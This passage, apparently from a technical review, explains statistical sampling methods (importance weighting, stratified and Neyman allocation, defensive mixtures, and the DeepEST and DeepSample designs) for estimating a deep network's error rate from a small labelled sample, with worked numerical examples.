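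*Active Risk Estimation* (Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues, 2010) derives a version of this rule for estimating a model's error rate, but its formula has an extra term because it uses a different estimator. The plain square root follows from a result in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (Chen and Choe, 2017), which concerns engineering simulations such as those of wind turbines. The simulator in that paper can give different results for the same input, so each input has only a probability of failure. If the input determined the result, the best plan would be to draw only failures, and the variance would be zero.

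The square-root rule requires scores with the right ratios between them, while ranking requires only the right order. If a score gives the low group 0.1% instead of 1%, the order stays the same but the selection probabilities change greatly.

### Other ways to use the weights

Drawing with replacement can pick the same input twice. In the example, about 13 of the 200 draws under proportional selection repeat an earlier one. Sawade and colleagues point out that the tester can reuse the label, so n draws may require fewer than n labels.

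The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* is for samples without repeats. It uses πᵢ, the chance that input i ends up anywhere in the sample:

θ̂ = (1/N) · Σ zᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the labelled inputs. A failure contributes 1/πᵢ with probability πᵢ, so its average contribution is again 1 and the estimate is unbiased.

πᵢ is hard to calculate for many designs that use unequal probabilities and a fixed number of labels. Zrnic and Candès avoid this in *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) by deciding at random, separately for each input, whether to label it, which sets πᵢ directly. The number of labels then varies from run to run. Its standard deviation is about 13 under proportional selection in the example, so a tester with a strict limit of 200 labels should aim for an average a little below 200.

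The *Hájek estimator* divides by the total weight in the sample instead of by nN:

θ̂ = Σ (zᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ (1/pᵢ).

The ratio estimator always gives an error rate between 0 and 100%, and its estimates of error rate and accuracy always add up to 100%. It is slightly biased because its numerator and denominator both vary. Sawade and colleagues note that the squared bias shrinks as 1/n², while the variance shrinks only as 1/n. Under proportional selection in the example, the bias is about 0.08 percentage points.

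The main advantage of the Hájek estimator is that it gives the same answer whether the tester counts failures or correct predictions. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator can give very different answers. Suppose the tester uses proportional selection and estimates accuracy by adding up weighted correct predictions. The network classifies nearly all the heavily weighted inputs correctly, so the estimate depends on how many of them happen to be in the sample, and its standard deviation is 13 points. Adding up weighted failures and subtracting the total from 1 reduces the standard deviation to 1.5 points. With the Hájek estimator, it is about 1.7 points either way.

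The Hájek estimator is steadier for common outcomes but not for rare ones. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, found it worse than the Hansen–Hurwitz form for many problems, especially when estimating small probabilities. In one simulation with 40 draws and a true probability of 1%, the Hájek estimator's mean squared error was about three times that of the Hansen–Hurwitz form. An accurate network rarely fails, so the Hansen–Hurwitz form, which weights the failures and leaves the denominator at nN, is usually the better choice for testing it.

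Sawade and colleagues use the Hájek form, which explains the extra term in their rule:

pᵢ proportional to √[(1 − 2R)(1 − confidenceᵢ) + R²],

where R is the error rate that the network's own confidences imply. With the correct probabilities in the example, high-scored inputs are 5.6 times as likely to be selected as low-scored ones, and the standard deviation is 1.1 points. The R² gives even an input with a confidence of 1 some chance of selection. But if the network is overconfident about almost everything, R will also be close to zero and offer little protection.

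### Sampling within strata

The tester can also fix the number of labels in each group. If stratum h contains N_h inputs and a random sample of n_h of them has a failure share of θ̂_h, the *stratified estimator* is

θ̂ = (N₁/N) · θ̂₁ + (N₂/N) · θ̂₂ + …,

and, apart from a small correction for sampling without replacement, its variance is the sum over strata of (N_h/N)² · θ_h(1 − θ_h)/n_h. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, prove that it is unbiased for any choice of strata, provided each one gets at least one label. A bad choice of strata can waste labels, but it can't bias the estimate.

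If each group's share of the labels matches its share of the pool, the low-scored group gets 180 and the high-scored group 20. The standard deviation is then 1.3 points. *Neyman allocation* improves on this by setting

n_h proportional to N_h · √[θ_h(1 − θ_h)].

The square root is the standard deviation of the outcomes within each group, 0.099 for the low-scored group and 0.490 for the high-scored one. Multiplying by group size gives 895 and 490, so the groups get 129 and 71 labels. The sample then contains about 30 failures. The standard deviation of the estimate falls to 0.98 points, slightly below the 1.03 points of the square-root rule, because the number of labels in each group no longer depends on chance.

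Neyman allocation requires the failure rate in each stratum, which the tester doesn't know and must replace with a proxy. To test language models, Liu and colleagues base the proxy on a smaller model, which they run ten times on each question. They assume that a question is easier the more often the smaller model's answers agree. On one benchmark, this reduced the mean squared error to 84% of that of simple random sampling, averaged over five budgets. Allocation by stratum size alone gave 91% and the true standard deviations gave 83%, so the proxy achieved most of the possible gain from better allocation.

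Guerriero and colleagues use the standard deviation of the *score* in each stratum as a substitute. This can be misleading, because a stratum whose inputs all have the same score would appear to need no labels even if 40% of those inputs failed.

A tester who weights inputs individually can get a similar gain by also predicting every outcome and correcting for the predictions' average error, a survey method that Zrnic and Candès use. If fᵢ is the predicted chance of failure for input i, the best selection probabilities are proportional to the typical size of the error zᵢ − fᵢ. With accurate predictions of 0.01 and 0.40, the standard deviation in the example is again 0.98 points. How closely a learned predictor can approach this depends on the labels available to train it.

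### What overconfidence does

Suppose the score is accurate for the high-scored group but gives the low-scored group a 0.1% chance of failure when the true chance is 1%. With proportional selection, only about 4 of the 200 labels now go to the 9,000 low-scored inputs. The sample contains about 78 failures, more than before, but the standard deviation of the estimate rises to 4.3 percentage points. Simple random sampling would be as precise with 25 labels.

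Individual runs differ greatly from this average. In about 96% of runs, the sample contains no low-scored failure, and the estimate is about 4.0%. The standard deviation among these runs is only about 0.35 points, so the estimates look precise even though nearly all of them are too low. In the other 4%, the sample includes a low-scored failure, which adds 20 points to the estimate. The estimate is unbiased because these rare, very high values balance the many low ones, but this is of little help to a tester who runs the procedure only once.

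Experiments show the same problem. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) estimated the approval rate for a presidential candidate's messaging from survey data, using a small neural network to choose whose answers to collect. When they trained the network on little data, its uncertainty scores were poor and led to some extreme selection probabilities, so the estimates were less precise than with uniform selection. They also chose which texts people should annotate using the confidence that GPT-4o, a language model, had stated in its own answers. These confidences were often too high, which again made the estimates unstable. Guerriero and colleagues saw sudden jumps in some of their accuracy estimates for the same reason.

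Taking the square root of the overconfident score prevents most of the damage. A low-scored failure then adds 1.4 points instead of 20, and the standard deviation is 1.2 points. Neyman allocation based on the same wrong score gives the low-scored group about 73 labels and a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Liu and colleagues switched from individual weights to strata because language models are often overconfident, and large weights on misjudged inputs dominated their estimates. Strata also limit the effect of a single extreme score, since an input with a score near zero is as likely to be selected as any other input in its stratum.

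### Mixing in uniform selection

A more direct safeguard is to choose some of the inputs uniformly. Hesterberg calls this a *defensive mixture*. If a share λ of the draws is uniform, the selection probability becomes

pᵢ′ = (1 − λ) · pᵢ + λ/N.

Every input has a probability of at least λ/N of being chosen on each draw, so a single draw can add at most 1/(nλ) to the estimate. With λ = 0.2 and 200 labels, that limit is 2.5 percentage points. The tester should divide by pᵢ′ for every failure, whether a uniform draw or a score-based draw selected it. Owen points out that dividing by only the probability from the type of draw that selected the input gives a higher variance.

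Here is the effect of mixing on proportional selection with the overconfident score:

| Uniform share λ | Effect of one low-scored failure | Failures found | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.5 points | 78 | 4.3 points |
| 10% | 4.1 points | 71 | 1.9 points |
| 20% | 2.3 points | 65 | 1.5 points |
| 50% | 1.0 point | 44 | 1.1 points |
| 100% | 0.5 points | 10 | 1.5 points |

With a 20% uniform share, the estimate is about as precise as under simple random sampling, and the sample still contains about 65 failures. DeepEST, the search method of Guerriero and colleagues described earlier, uses the same share. A 50% share gives a better estimate in this example.

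The uniform share also limits the damage from a misleading score. In the worst case, every failure has a score of zero. The standard deviation would then be 3.5 points with λ = 0.2, a little over twice that of simple random sampling, and 2.2 points with λ = 0.5.

The tester could instead leave the selection alone and cap large weights afterwards, but this brings back bias. If they used the overconfident score without mixing and counted each low-scored failure as at most 2.5 points, the average estimate would be about 4.1%. Uniform mixing avoids this bias because its smaller weights match the actual chances of selection.

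Hesterberg generally uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5 and finds that the exact value matters little as long as it isn't close to zero. Zrnic and Candès tune λ on past labelled data if they have any. When they update the model as labels arrive, they use 0.5 by default.

Li and colleagues try to choose the amount of mixing from the data. They spend part of the budget on initial labels and use these to estimate where the model's errors are large. They then choose the mixture with the lowest estimated variance, allowing for mistakes in the error estimates. They prove that, given enough data and initial labels that lead to the right mixture, the resulting estimate is at least as precise as those from uniform and score-based selection. In their experiments, the method was almost never worse than either.

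Their preferred mixture raises each original probability to the power 1 − ρ and rescales the results, where ρ runs from 0 (score only) to 1 (uniform). If the original probabilities are proportional to the score, ρ = 0.5 gives the square-root rule. Unlike a defensive mixture, this one sets no minimum selection probability when ρ is below 1, so an input with a score of zero still cannot be selected.

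Tuning is harder when failures are rare. If the tester spent 100 initial labels on random inputs from the example, about 90 would come from the low-scored group. There is a 40% chance that none of these would be a failure, in which case the tester would see no sign that the score is overconfident. Choosing a fixed share of inputs uniformly at random doesn't require the tester to discover this problem first.

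### Changes in the data

If new data make a network's scores less reliable, the estimate of the error rate becomes less precise but stays unbiased. The proof that the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator is unbiased uses only the selection probabilities, which the tester sets and so knows exactly. It does not depend on the training data or how well the score predicts failure.

The pool must still represent actual use. Suppose a hospital collects its pool in March and replaces its scanners in April. The weighted labels give an unbiased estimate of the error rate on the March scans, but that estimate could be far from the error rate on scans from the new machines. No weights can correct this, since the new scans had no chance of selection, so the hospital would have to collect a new pool.

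The scores can still be useful when the data changes. Sawade and colleagues trained a spam filter on emails received up to February 2008 and tested it on later ones, where its error rate was 2.45%. Their method estimated that rate about as accurately with 70 labels as random selection did with 200. It also did better than random selection for a classifier trained to tell 4s from 9s in one collection of handwritten digits and tested on another.

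They then replaced these models with naive Bayes classifiers, which are simple models that often give extreme probabilities. These classifiers made some errors with very high confidence, and the selection method rarely chose those errors, so random selection gave better estimates. The data had changed in the same way for both types of model, which suggests that overconfidence did more harm than the change in the data. The tests used simple two-class models, so they don't show how often deep networks will have this problem.

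### Confidence intervals

The usual 95% confidence interval for the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator is

θ̂ ± 1.96 · s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the n values zᵢ/(N·pᵢ), with zeros for correct predictions. The formula assumes that estimates from repeated samples follow a roughly normal curve. With very unequal weights and few failures this can be badly wrong, because a sample without any heavily weighted failures gives a low estimate and a small s at the same time.

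For the example, these are approximate shares of the intervals that would contain the true error rate:

| Selection | Standard deviation | 95% intervals that contain θ |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 1.5 points | 92% |
| Proportional, accurate score | 1.5 points | 61% |
| Square root, accurate score | 1.0 point | 91% |
| Neyman allocation, accurate rates | 1.0 point | 91% |
| Proportional, overconfident score | 4.3 points | 30% |
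| The same, with 20% uniform | 1.5 points | 62% |
| The same, with 50% uniform | 1.1 points | 85% |

Proportional selection with an accurate score gives an estimate with the same standard deviation as simple random sampling, but its confidence intervals are much less reliable. Drawing 20% of the sample uniformly at random restores the precision of the estimate but not the reliability of the intervals. About two-thirds of samples drawn this way still contain no failure with a low score, and most of these give an interval entirely below 4.9%.

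Published results are more encouraging. In the spam-filter experiment, Sawade and colleagues' intervals contained the true error rate less often than they should have, but came closer to the target than intervals from random samples. When failures are rare, a random sample may contain none, which gives an interval of zero width. In the survey experiment by Li and colleagues, intervals from all three methods reached the 90% target. But the survey measured approval of a candidate's messaging, which is not a rare outcome, so the results may not hold for an accurate network with a few confident failures.

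When a sample contains no low-scored failures, the tester can calculate a separate upper limit on the failure rate among low-scored inputs. With the overconfident score, the sample includes about four low-scored inputs, none of which fail. At 95% confidence, the failure rate in that group, which makes up 90% of the pool, could still be as high as 53%. With 37 labeled low-scored inputs and no failures, the limit is 7.8%, which could still add 7 percentage points to the overall error rate.

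### Warning signs in the weights

A common check is the *effective sample size*,

n_e = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ = 1/pᵢ and the sums run over the sample. It equals n when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. With the overconfident score in the example, 200 labels have an effective sample size of about 5, and each low-scored label carries around 22% of the total weight.

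In an example from Owen, a software project with ten tasks is expected to take about 18 days, and he estimates the chance that it takes more than 70. To make long projects more common in his simulation, he first multiplied the average length of every task by four. In 10,000 simulated projects, the effective sample size was only 4.9, and one project carried 43% of the weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks most likely to delay the whole project and ran 200,000 simulations. This raised the effective sample size to about 7,470, and the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with ordinary simulation.

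An estimate can be precise even when its effective sample size (n_e) is low. The formula for n_e assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcomes, which is false when the tester selects likely failures. For proportional selection with the accurate score, n_e is only about 45, yet the estimate is as precise as one from 200 random labels. Li and colleagues use the same term for a different quantity, the number of uniformly chosen labels that would give the same variance. By their definition, the effective sample size in this case is 200.

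The largest possible weight is easier to interpret, and the tester can calculate it before labeling any inputs because the selection probabilities are known for the whole pool. For the input with the smallest pᵢ, 1/(nN·pᵢ) is the most that a single draw could add to the estimated error rate. If this is 20 percentage points and the tester expects an error rate of about 5%, the plan needs more uniform selection. To keep the effect of one draw to at most 1 percentage point with 200 labels, whatever the score, λ must be at least 1/(200 × 0.01), or 0.5.

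## How do sampling methods for deep networks use the scores?

Published sampling methods for deep networks differ mainly in how they use a score. Some use it to divide the pool into strata, some to set each input's selection probability, and some to do both. One early method tries to make the sample resemble the pool rather than to find failures.

### Matching the pool

In 2019, Li and colleagues proposed *confidence-based stratified sampling*. The tester sorts the pool by confidence and divides it into three strata: the most confident 80%, the next 10% and the least confident 10%. The most confident stratum gets 20% of the labels and the other two get 40% each. With 10,000 inputs and 200 labels, the 8,000 most confident inputs get 40 labels and each group of 1,000 gets 80. An input in either of the smaller strata is 16 times as likely to be labelled as one in the largest. The tester then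 weights each stratum's failure share by the stratum's size.

This plan suits a network that rarely fails when it is confident. Each failure among the 40 confident labels adds 2 percentage points to the estimated error rate, while each failure in the other two strata adds 0.125 points. If the network fails on 1% of the confident inputs, that stratum contributes a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If it fails on 20% of them, the stratum contributes 5.1 points, compared with 2.8 for a simple random sample from a pool with a 20% error rate. Li and colleagues consider the method fragile for this reason, since testers most need an estimate when the new data may not suit the model.

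Later papers can mislead readers about this method. Guerriero and colleagues (2021) describe it as favouring high-confidence inputs, which is the opposite of the original plan.

Li and colleagues preferred their other method, *cross-entropy sampling*, which uses the activation trace of the last hidden layer. The network computes its prediction directly from this layer, so the trace should be closely related to accuracy. They also expected the trace to stay informative when the data change. Developers often adapt a network to a new task by retraining only its output layer, which suggests that the hidden layers remain useful.

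The method divides each neuron's output range into 20 equal sections and finds the share of the pool in each. It then looks for a sample with similar shares. For one neuron, the mismatch is the *cross-entropy*

−(P₁ log T₁ + … + P₂₀ log T₂₀),

where P₁ to P₂₀ are the shares in the pool and T₁ to T₂₀ are those in the sample. This is smallest when the two sets of shares are equal. Li and colleagues average it over the neurons, as if the neurons were independent. A few hundred inputs could never match the pool on every combination of sections, because even ten neurons have 20¹⁰ combinations.

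Checking every possible sample would take too long, so the program builds one in steps, starting with 30 random inputs. It draws 300 random groups of five inputs, adds the group that gives the lowest average cross-entropy, and repeats this until the sample is full. For a sample of 200, it compares 10,200 groups over 34 rounds before anyone labels an input.

The estimated error rate is the share of failures in the sample. Li and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, but their argument assumes that the sample and the pool have the same distribution, which the search can't guarantee. Suppose there is only one neuron, and 1% of the pool falls in a rare section where the network fails half the time. Elsewhere it fails on 2% of inputs, so the true error rate is 2.48%. In a sample of 50, the cross-entropy is infinite if the sample has no inputs from the rare section and lowest if it has exactly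 one. With one input, the rare section makes up 2% of the sample, twice its share of the pool, and the estimate averages 2.96%. The tester can't correct this by weighting, because the search doesn't provide selection probabilities.

### DeepEST step by step

Guerriero and colleagues introduced DeepEST in 2021 to find failures and estimate the error rate from the same labels. It is based on *adaptive web sampling*, a survey method for finding members of rare populations.

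Each input has a weight wᵢ. DeepSample (Guerriero et al.) describes it more clearly, as the input's score if the score passes a threshold and zero otherwise. For confidence, the score is 1 − confidence, and inputs with confidence below 0.7 pass. For DSA, the threshold is the mean plus two standard deviations. For LSA, it is the mean plus the *variance*, so which inputs pass depends on the scale of the scores. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the threshold is 0.01 above the mean, or a tenth of a standard deviation. If we multiply all the scores by 100, the standard deviation becomes 10 and the threshold is 100 above the mean, or ten standard deviations.

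The program draws the first input uniformly at random. For each later draw, it uses the weights with probability 0.8 and draws uniformly from the remaining inputs with probability 0.2. It never returns an input to the pool. At draw k, a remaining input i therefore has the selection probability

qᵢ = 0.8 · wᵢ/W + 0.2/(N − k + 1),

where W is the total weight of the remaining inputs. After labelling the input, the tester calculates an estimate for this draw alone:

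θ̂ₖ = (failures found before draw k + zᵢ/qᵢ) / N.

For the first draw, the estimate is 1 if the input is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The final estimate is the average over all n draws.

Suppose a pool has ten inputs, A to J. Inputs A and B pass the threshold, with scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and the other eight do not. The network fails on A and on J, a confident error, so the true error rate is 20%. Three draws might go like this:

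| Draw | Input | Selection probability | Failure? | Estimate for this draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 1/10 = 0.100 | No | 0% |
| 2 | A | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2/9 = 0.502 | Yes | (0 + 1/0.502)/10 = 19.9% |
| 3 | B | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2/8 = 0.825 | No | (1 + 0)/10 = 10% |

The final estimate is the average of the last column, about 10%.

The third draw could instead have selected J, which had a probability of only 0.025. The estimate for that draw would then have been (1 + 40)/10, or 410%, and the final estimate 143%. Such absurd values occur because the pool is tiny. In a pool of 10,000 with 200 labels, a confident failure adds about 2.5 percentage points when the tester first draws it.

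Yet the estimate for the third draw is unbiased, because 0.975 × 10% + 0.025 × 410% = 20%. The same is true of every draw. The tester knows how many failures the earlier draws found, and zᵢ/qᵢ equals, on average, the number still in the pool. Whatever the earlier draws selected, these two numbers add up, on average, to the total number of failures, so the average of the estimates is also unbiased.

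DeepEST's sampling method is less adaptive than its name suggests. In the DeepSample formula, an input's weight depends only on its own score, so finding a failure does not steer the next draw towards similar inputs. Earlier draws matter only because they remove inputs from the pool. The 2021 paper instead defines the weights using the scores of inputs already selected. Taken literally, its formula gives every remaining input past the threshold the same chance of selection, because those scores add up to the same total for each one. Anyone reproducing the method should check which formula the program uses.

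The program can also run out of inputs past the threshold. This probably happened with the digit network mentioned earlier, where the number of failures found hardly varied between runs. W is then zero and the formula no longer works, so the program has to draw uniformly and the tester has to use the uniform probability in the estimate.

### Combining confidence and distance

One version of DeepEST uses the combined score described earlier, confidence × (1 − normalised DSA), with DSA rescaled from 0 to 1. Guerriero and colleagues treat confidence as the chance of a correct prediction if training had been perfect. Multiplying by (1 − normalised DSA) lowers this chance for inputs far from the training data, where training was probably less adequate.

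For example, an input with a confidence of 0.95 and a normalised DSA of 0.30 gets 0.95 × 0.70, or 0.665. The 2021 paper lists 0.7 as the threshold for this version. If the threshold applies to the product, this input falls below it and passes despite its high confidence. The product cannot exceed the confidence, so more inputs pass than with confidence alone. That helps DeepEST reach unfamiliar inputs on which the network is confident, but it can also mean labelling many inputs that the network predicts correctly.

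Normalised DSA is not really a probability. The input with the highest DSA in the pool always gets a combined value of zero, even if the network's confidence is 0.99, as if the network were certain to be wrong.

### The five DeepSample designs

Guerriero and colleagues added five designs in DeepSample, which differ in how they use the score:

| Design | Role of the score | How the program draws inputs |
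|---|---|---|
| SUPS | Sets probabilities | From the whole pool, with repeats allowed |
| RHC-S | Sets probabilities | One from each of n random groups |
| SSRS | Forms strata and divides the labels among them | At random within each stratum |
| GBS | Forms strata | From the stratum where another label seems most useful |
| 2-UPS | Forms strata and sets their probabilities | Picks a stratum, then a random input from it |

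SUPS, or *simple unequal probability sampling*, is the proportional selection described earlier, with the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator.

RHC-S is named after the statisticians Rao, Hartley and Cochran. It divides the pool at random into as many groups as there are labels. With 10,000 inputs and 200 labels, each group has 50 inputs. The program then draws one input from each group with probability proportional to its score, so it can't draw the same input twice. It weights each failure by the group's total score divided by the input's score. In a group with a total of 5, a failure with a score of 0.5 counts as 10 failures, and one with a score of 0.02 counts as 250, which adds 2.5 percentage points to the estimated error rate. Asgari and colleagues describe RHC-S as a series of draws from the pool without replacement and don't mention the groups. If it worked that way, the selection probabilities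 would be different and the group formula would not be valid.

SSRS, *stratified simple random sampling*, uses *k-means clustering* to group inputs into ten strata by score. K-means places ten centres among the scores, assigns each input to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its inputs' scores, and repeats the last two steps. Guerriero and colleagues chose ten strata after trying 6, 8, 10 and 12 on 30 random samples from the digit data. SSRS then allocates labels to each stratum in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its scores. If a stratum of 9,000 inputs has a standard deviation of 0.02 and one of 1,000 has 0.12, the products are 180 and 120, so the strata get 120 and 80 of 200 labels. As the previous section explained, variation in the scores can be a poor substitute for variation in the outcomes.

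GBS, or *gradient-based sampling*, uses the outcomes themselves. It forms the same kind of strata but decides where to draw next after each label. In the version Asgari and colleagues give, it chooses the stratum with the largest value of

(N_h/N)² · V_h / (n_h + 1)²,

where N_h is the stratum's size, n_h is the number of labels it has so far, and V_h is the estimated variance of its outcomes. Suppose two strata hold 90% and 10% of the pool, and each has ten labels. If the larger has one failure and the smaller has four, the values are about 0.0006 and 0.00002, so the next label goes to the larger stratum.

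If the larger stratum's ten labels had contained no failures, V_h would be zero, and GBS would stop sampling there. This can bias the estimate. If a stratum's true failure rate is 10%, ten random labels contain no failures in 35% of runs. If the estimate stays at zero in those runs while the others continue to 100 labels, the average estimate across all runs is 6.9%. The stratified estimator is unbiased when the tester fixes the allocation beforehand, but here the allocation depends on the outcomes. The tester can add an imaginary failure and an imaginary correct prediction to each stratum when calculating V_h, though not when estimating the error rate. GBS can then keep sampling every stratum, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

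2-UPS, *two-stage unequal probability sampling*, selects a stratum with probability proportional to its total score, then draws an input uniformly within it. In effect, it replaces each input's score with the average for its stratum. This limits how much a single failure with a very low score can add to the estimate. Suppose the pool has N = 10,000 inputs, the sample has n = 200, and a stratum of 8,000 inputs has 10% of the pool's total score. Each sampled failure from this stratum adds 4 percentage points to the estimate. Under SUPS, a failure there whose score is a tenth of the stratum average would add 40 points. 2-UPS can also select an input with a score of zero if another input in its stratum has a positive score.

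### More designs from survey sampling

In their 2026 study of code models, Asgari and colleagues added six designs that were new to network testing. Two of them use *systematic sampling*, one with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator and the other with the Hájek estimator. Systematic sampling gives each input an interval whose length is n times its share of the total score. The program lays the intervals end to end, picks a random starting point between 0 and 1, and moves along the line in steps of 1, selecting the input at each stop. It caps every interval at 1 to avoid selecting an input twice. The sample will then have fewer than n inputs unless the tester lengthens the other intervals to compensate.

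*Pivotal sampling* chooses inputs by comparing two at a time. If their chances of selection are 0.3 and 0.5, one input's chance drops to 0 and the other's rises to 0.8. The input that started at 0.5 gets the higher chance 62.5% of the time, so its average chance is still 0.5. The method repeats this step until every input is either selected or excluded.

The other three designs use strata. *K-center* sampling picks a score as its first centre, then repeatedly adds the score farthest from all existing centres. *D² sampling* instead picks each further centre at random, with probability proportional to the squared distance from the nearest existing centre. Both assign each input to its closest centre and sample at random within the resulting strata. A few extreme scores can get their own strata, which leaves fewer for the rest of the pool. The last design, MCUCB, chooses which stratum to sample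 next using each stratum's estimated failure rate plus an allowance for uncertainty. Because of this allowance, MCUCB can continue sampling a stratum whose first few labels contain no failures.

### Why the scale of a score matters

Proportional selection, as in SUPS, depends on the ratios between scores. DeepSample changes these ratios when it rescales LSA and DSA to run from 0 to 1. The change comes from subtracting the lowest score, since dividing every score by the range leaves the ratios the same.

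Selection can therefore remain close to uniform after rescaling. Suppose 500 of 10,000 inputs have unusually high DSA. After the minimum is subtracted, their scores average 1.5, compared with 0.6 for the other 9,500. Under proportional selection, the 500 high-DSA inputs get about 23 of 200 labels, while simple random sampling would give them 10. If DeepEST's threshold separates the same two groups, the high-DSA inputs get about 162 labels, even though the DSA scores are unchanged.

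This may explain why SUPS and DeepEST found such different numbers of failures when guided by DSA in the DeepSample experiments. On the digit data, labeling 200 inputs revealed an average of 25 failures with SUPS and 73 with DeepEST, compared with 15 for random sampling. The difference was much smaller when confidence was used instead, with 70 failures for SUPS and 80 for DeepEST.

Outliers cause a different problem if the tester adds a constant so that every input can be selected. Suppose ordinary inputs score about 1, suspicious ones score 5, and a single outlier scores 1,000. If the minimum is 0, rescaling to the range 0 to 1 gives 0.001, 0.005 and 1. Adding 0.01 raises the first two to 0.011 and 0.015, so a suspicious input is only about 1.4 times as likely to be drawn as an ordinary one, instead of five times. An outlier in DSA also weakens DeepEST's combined score, because nearly every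 other input then has a normalised DSA close to zero and its score depends almost entirely on confidence.

Outliers can also distort a threshold. In a pool of 10,000 with these scores and few suspicious inputs, the outlier alone raises the standard deviation to about 10. A threshold of the mean plus two standard deviations is then about 21, and the suspicious inputs fall below it. A tester can avoid this by setting the threshold to select a fixed share of the pool, such as the top 5%.

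For models that predict a number, DeepSample adds the absolute value of the lowest score, rounded up, to every score instead of rescaling them. If the lowest LSA is −7.3, it adds 8, which makes every score positive. If the lowest is 5, it adds 5, even though the scores are already positive. Scores of 5 and 20 then become 10 and 25, so the more surprising input is only 2.5 times as likely to be drawn as the other, instead of four times.

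The tester can check for all of these effects before labelling starts. Adding up the selection probabilities of the most suspicious 5% of the pool gives the expected number of labels for those inputs. If that number is close to 5% of the labelling budget, the score has little influence on which inputs are sampled.

### Testing and retraining in a cycle

Developers often retrain a network after testing it, so a hospital might have to test several versions in turn. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2023) proposes a cycle that collects labels only when accuracy seems to have dropped. After the developers train, check and deploy a network, a program called a *pseudo-oracle* monitors it in use, checking whether its predictions are right without using the correct labels. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the researchers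 assumed that one type of form accepted only 0, 3, 6, 8 and 9, so the program could reject a prediction of 7 for that form.

People start labelling when the pseudo-oracle estimates that accuracy has fallen below 80%, or more than 5 percentage points below the accuracy measured before release. DeepEST then selects the inputs, making half its draws uniformly at random instead of a fifth. The newly labelled inputs go into the training set and the *verification set*, which developers use to check the next version. An earlier form of the cycle, in Guerriero's 2022 thesis, used simple random sampling because it aimed for an accurate estimate and did not need extra failures.

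The cycle depends on the pseudo-oracle detecting a problem. When the researchers swapped the labels 2 and 7 in new data, accuracy fell from 86% to 70%. A pseudo-oracle that relied only on the network and its training data never triggered any labelling, but the one with rules about the forms did. Labelling a small random sample in every cycle would give the tester some protection against drops that the pseudo-oracle misses.

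### Using the same labels for a new version

A scan's correct label stays the same when the hospital updates its network, so the tester can run the new version on the old labelled sample and weight its failures using the original selection probabilities. This gives an unbiased estimate of the new version's error rate on the same pool, even though the scores came from the old version. For the estimate to be unbiased, every input on which the new version fails must have had some chance of selection, and the developers must not have used the labelled inputs to build or choose the new version.

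In the previous section's example, the tester labelled 100 inputs from each of two groups. Each low-scored label represented 90 inputs and each high-scored label represented 10. Suppose a new version fails on different inputs in the same sample:

| Version | Low-scored failures | High-scored failures | Estimated failures in the pool | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 | 40 | 1 × 90 + 40 × 10 = 490 | 4.9% |
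| New | 2 | 15 | 2 × 90 + 15 × 10 = 330 | 3.3% |

The number of failures in the sample has fallen by 59%, but the estimated error rate has fallen by only 33%. The difference between the versions depends only on inputs where one fails and the other doesn't, so using the same sample for both often gives a more precise comparison than using separate samples.

The old sample may still be inefficient for the new version. Inputs where the old version was confident had low selection probabilities, so if the new version fails mostly on those inputs, each failure gets a large weight. The tester could add a new sample guided by the new version's scores.

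To reuse a sample, the tester has to save the labels and a record of how the inputs were selected. For DeepEST, that record must include the order of the draws and the selection probability at each one. A GBS sample is harder to reuse because the failures of the old version of the network influenced how many labels each stratum received.

Once developers retrain the network on the labelled inputs, they can no longer use those inputs to test it fairly. If the network memorises all 200 answers, it will make no mistakes on the sample, and any weighted estimate of its error rate will be zero. Weighting by the selection probabilities can't correct for this, because they reflect only how the tester chose the inputs, not what the network later learned from them. A tester who needs labels for both retraining and testing can set some aside for testing, at random within each stratum, before retraining.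 If half are set aside, each reserved label represents twice as many inputs as before.

The reserved labels also need to keep their weights when they enter a verification set. Without the weights, the measured accuracy would usually be too low. The 2023 cycle uses this accuracy to help decide when to start labelling again, so an underestimate could delay the response to a real drop. Developers who repeatedly compare new versions on the same reserved labels will tend to favour versions that happen to do well on them, so they need fresh labels for a final test.

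## Do the scores improve error estimates in experiments?

Researchers test a sampling method on a fully labeled pool. They hide the labels, use the method to choose a few hundred inputs, estimate the error rate from the labels of those inputs, and repeat this many times to compute the RMSE of the estimates. In most published experiments, score-based methods found many more failures than simple random sampling, but their error-rate estimates were about as accurate or less accurate. A few designs gave more accurate estimates than random sampling, usually by a modest amount.

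The *relative precision* of a method is the mean squared error of random sampling (its RMSE squared) divided by the method's mean squared error. A value of 2 means that random sampling would need twice as many labels to match the method. Most of the studies ran each experiment 30 times, which makes this ratio uncertain. If two methods were equally good and their errors were normally distributed, the measured ratio would fall between about 0.5 and 2 in 95% of comparisons.

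### Making the sample resemble the pool

In 2019, Li and colleagues reported that cross-entropy sampling, which picks inputs whose hidden-layer activity matches that of the pool, needed about half as many labels as random sampling. They tested it on LeNet, VGG and ResNet image networks.

A relative precision of 2 means that a method needs half as many labels for the same precision. In 2021, Guerriero and colleagues tested cross-entropy sampling on five networks, using 200 labels for each. Its relative precision was 2.5 on one digit-recognition network and between 0.8 and 1.1 on the other four.

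Bias may be part of the reason, since cross-entropy sampling uses the raw share of failures in its sample as the error estimate. One of the five networks failed on 19.3% of CIFAR-10 images, so representative samples of 200 images would contain about 38.7 failures on average. The actual samples averaged 33.8 failures over 30 runs, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

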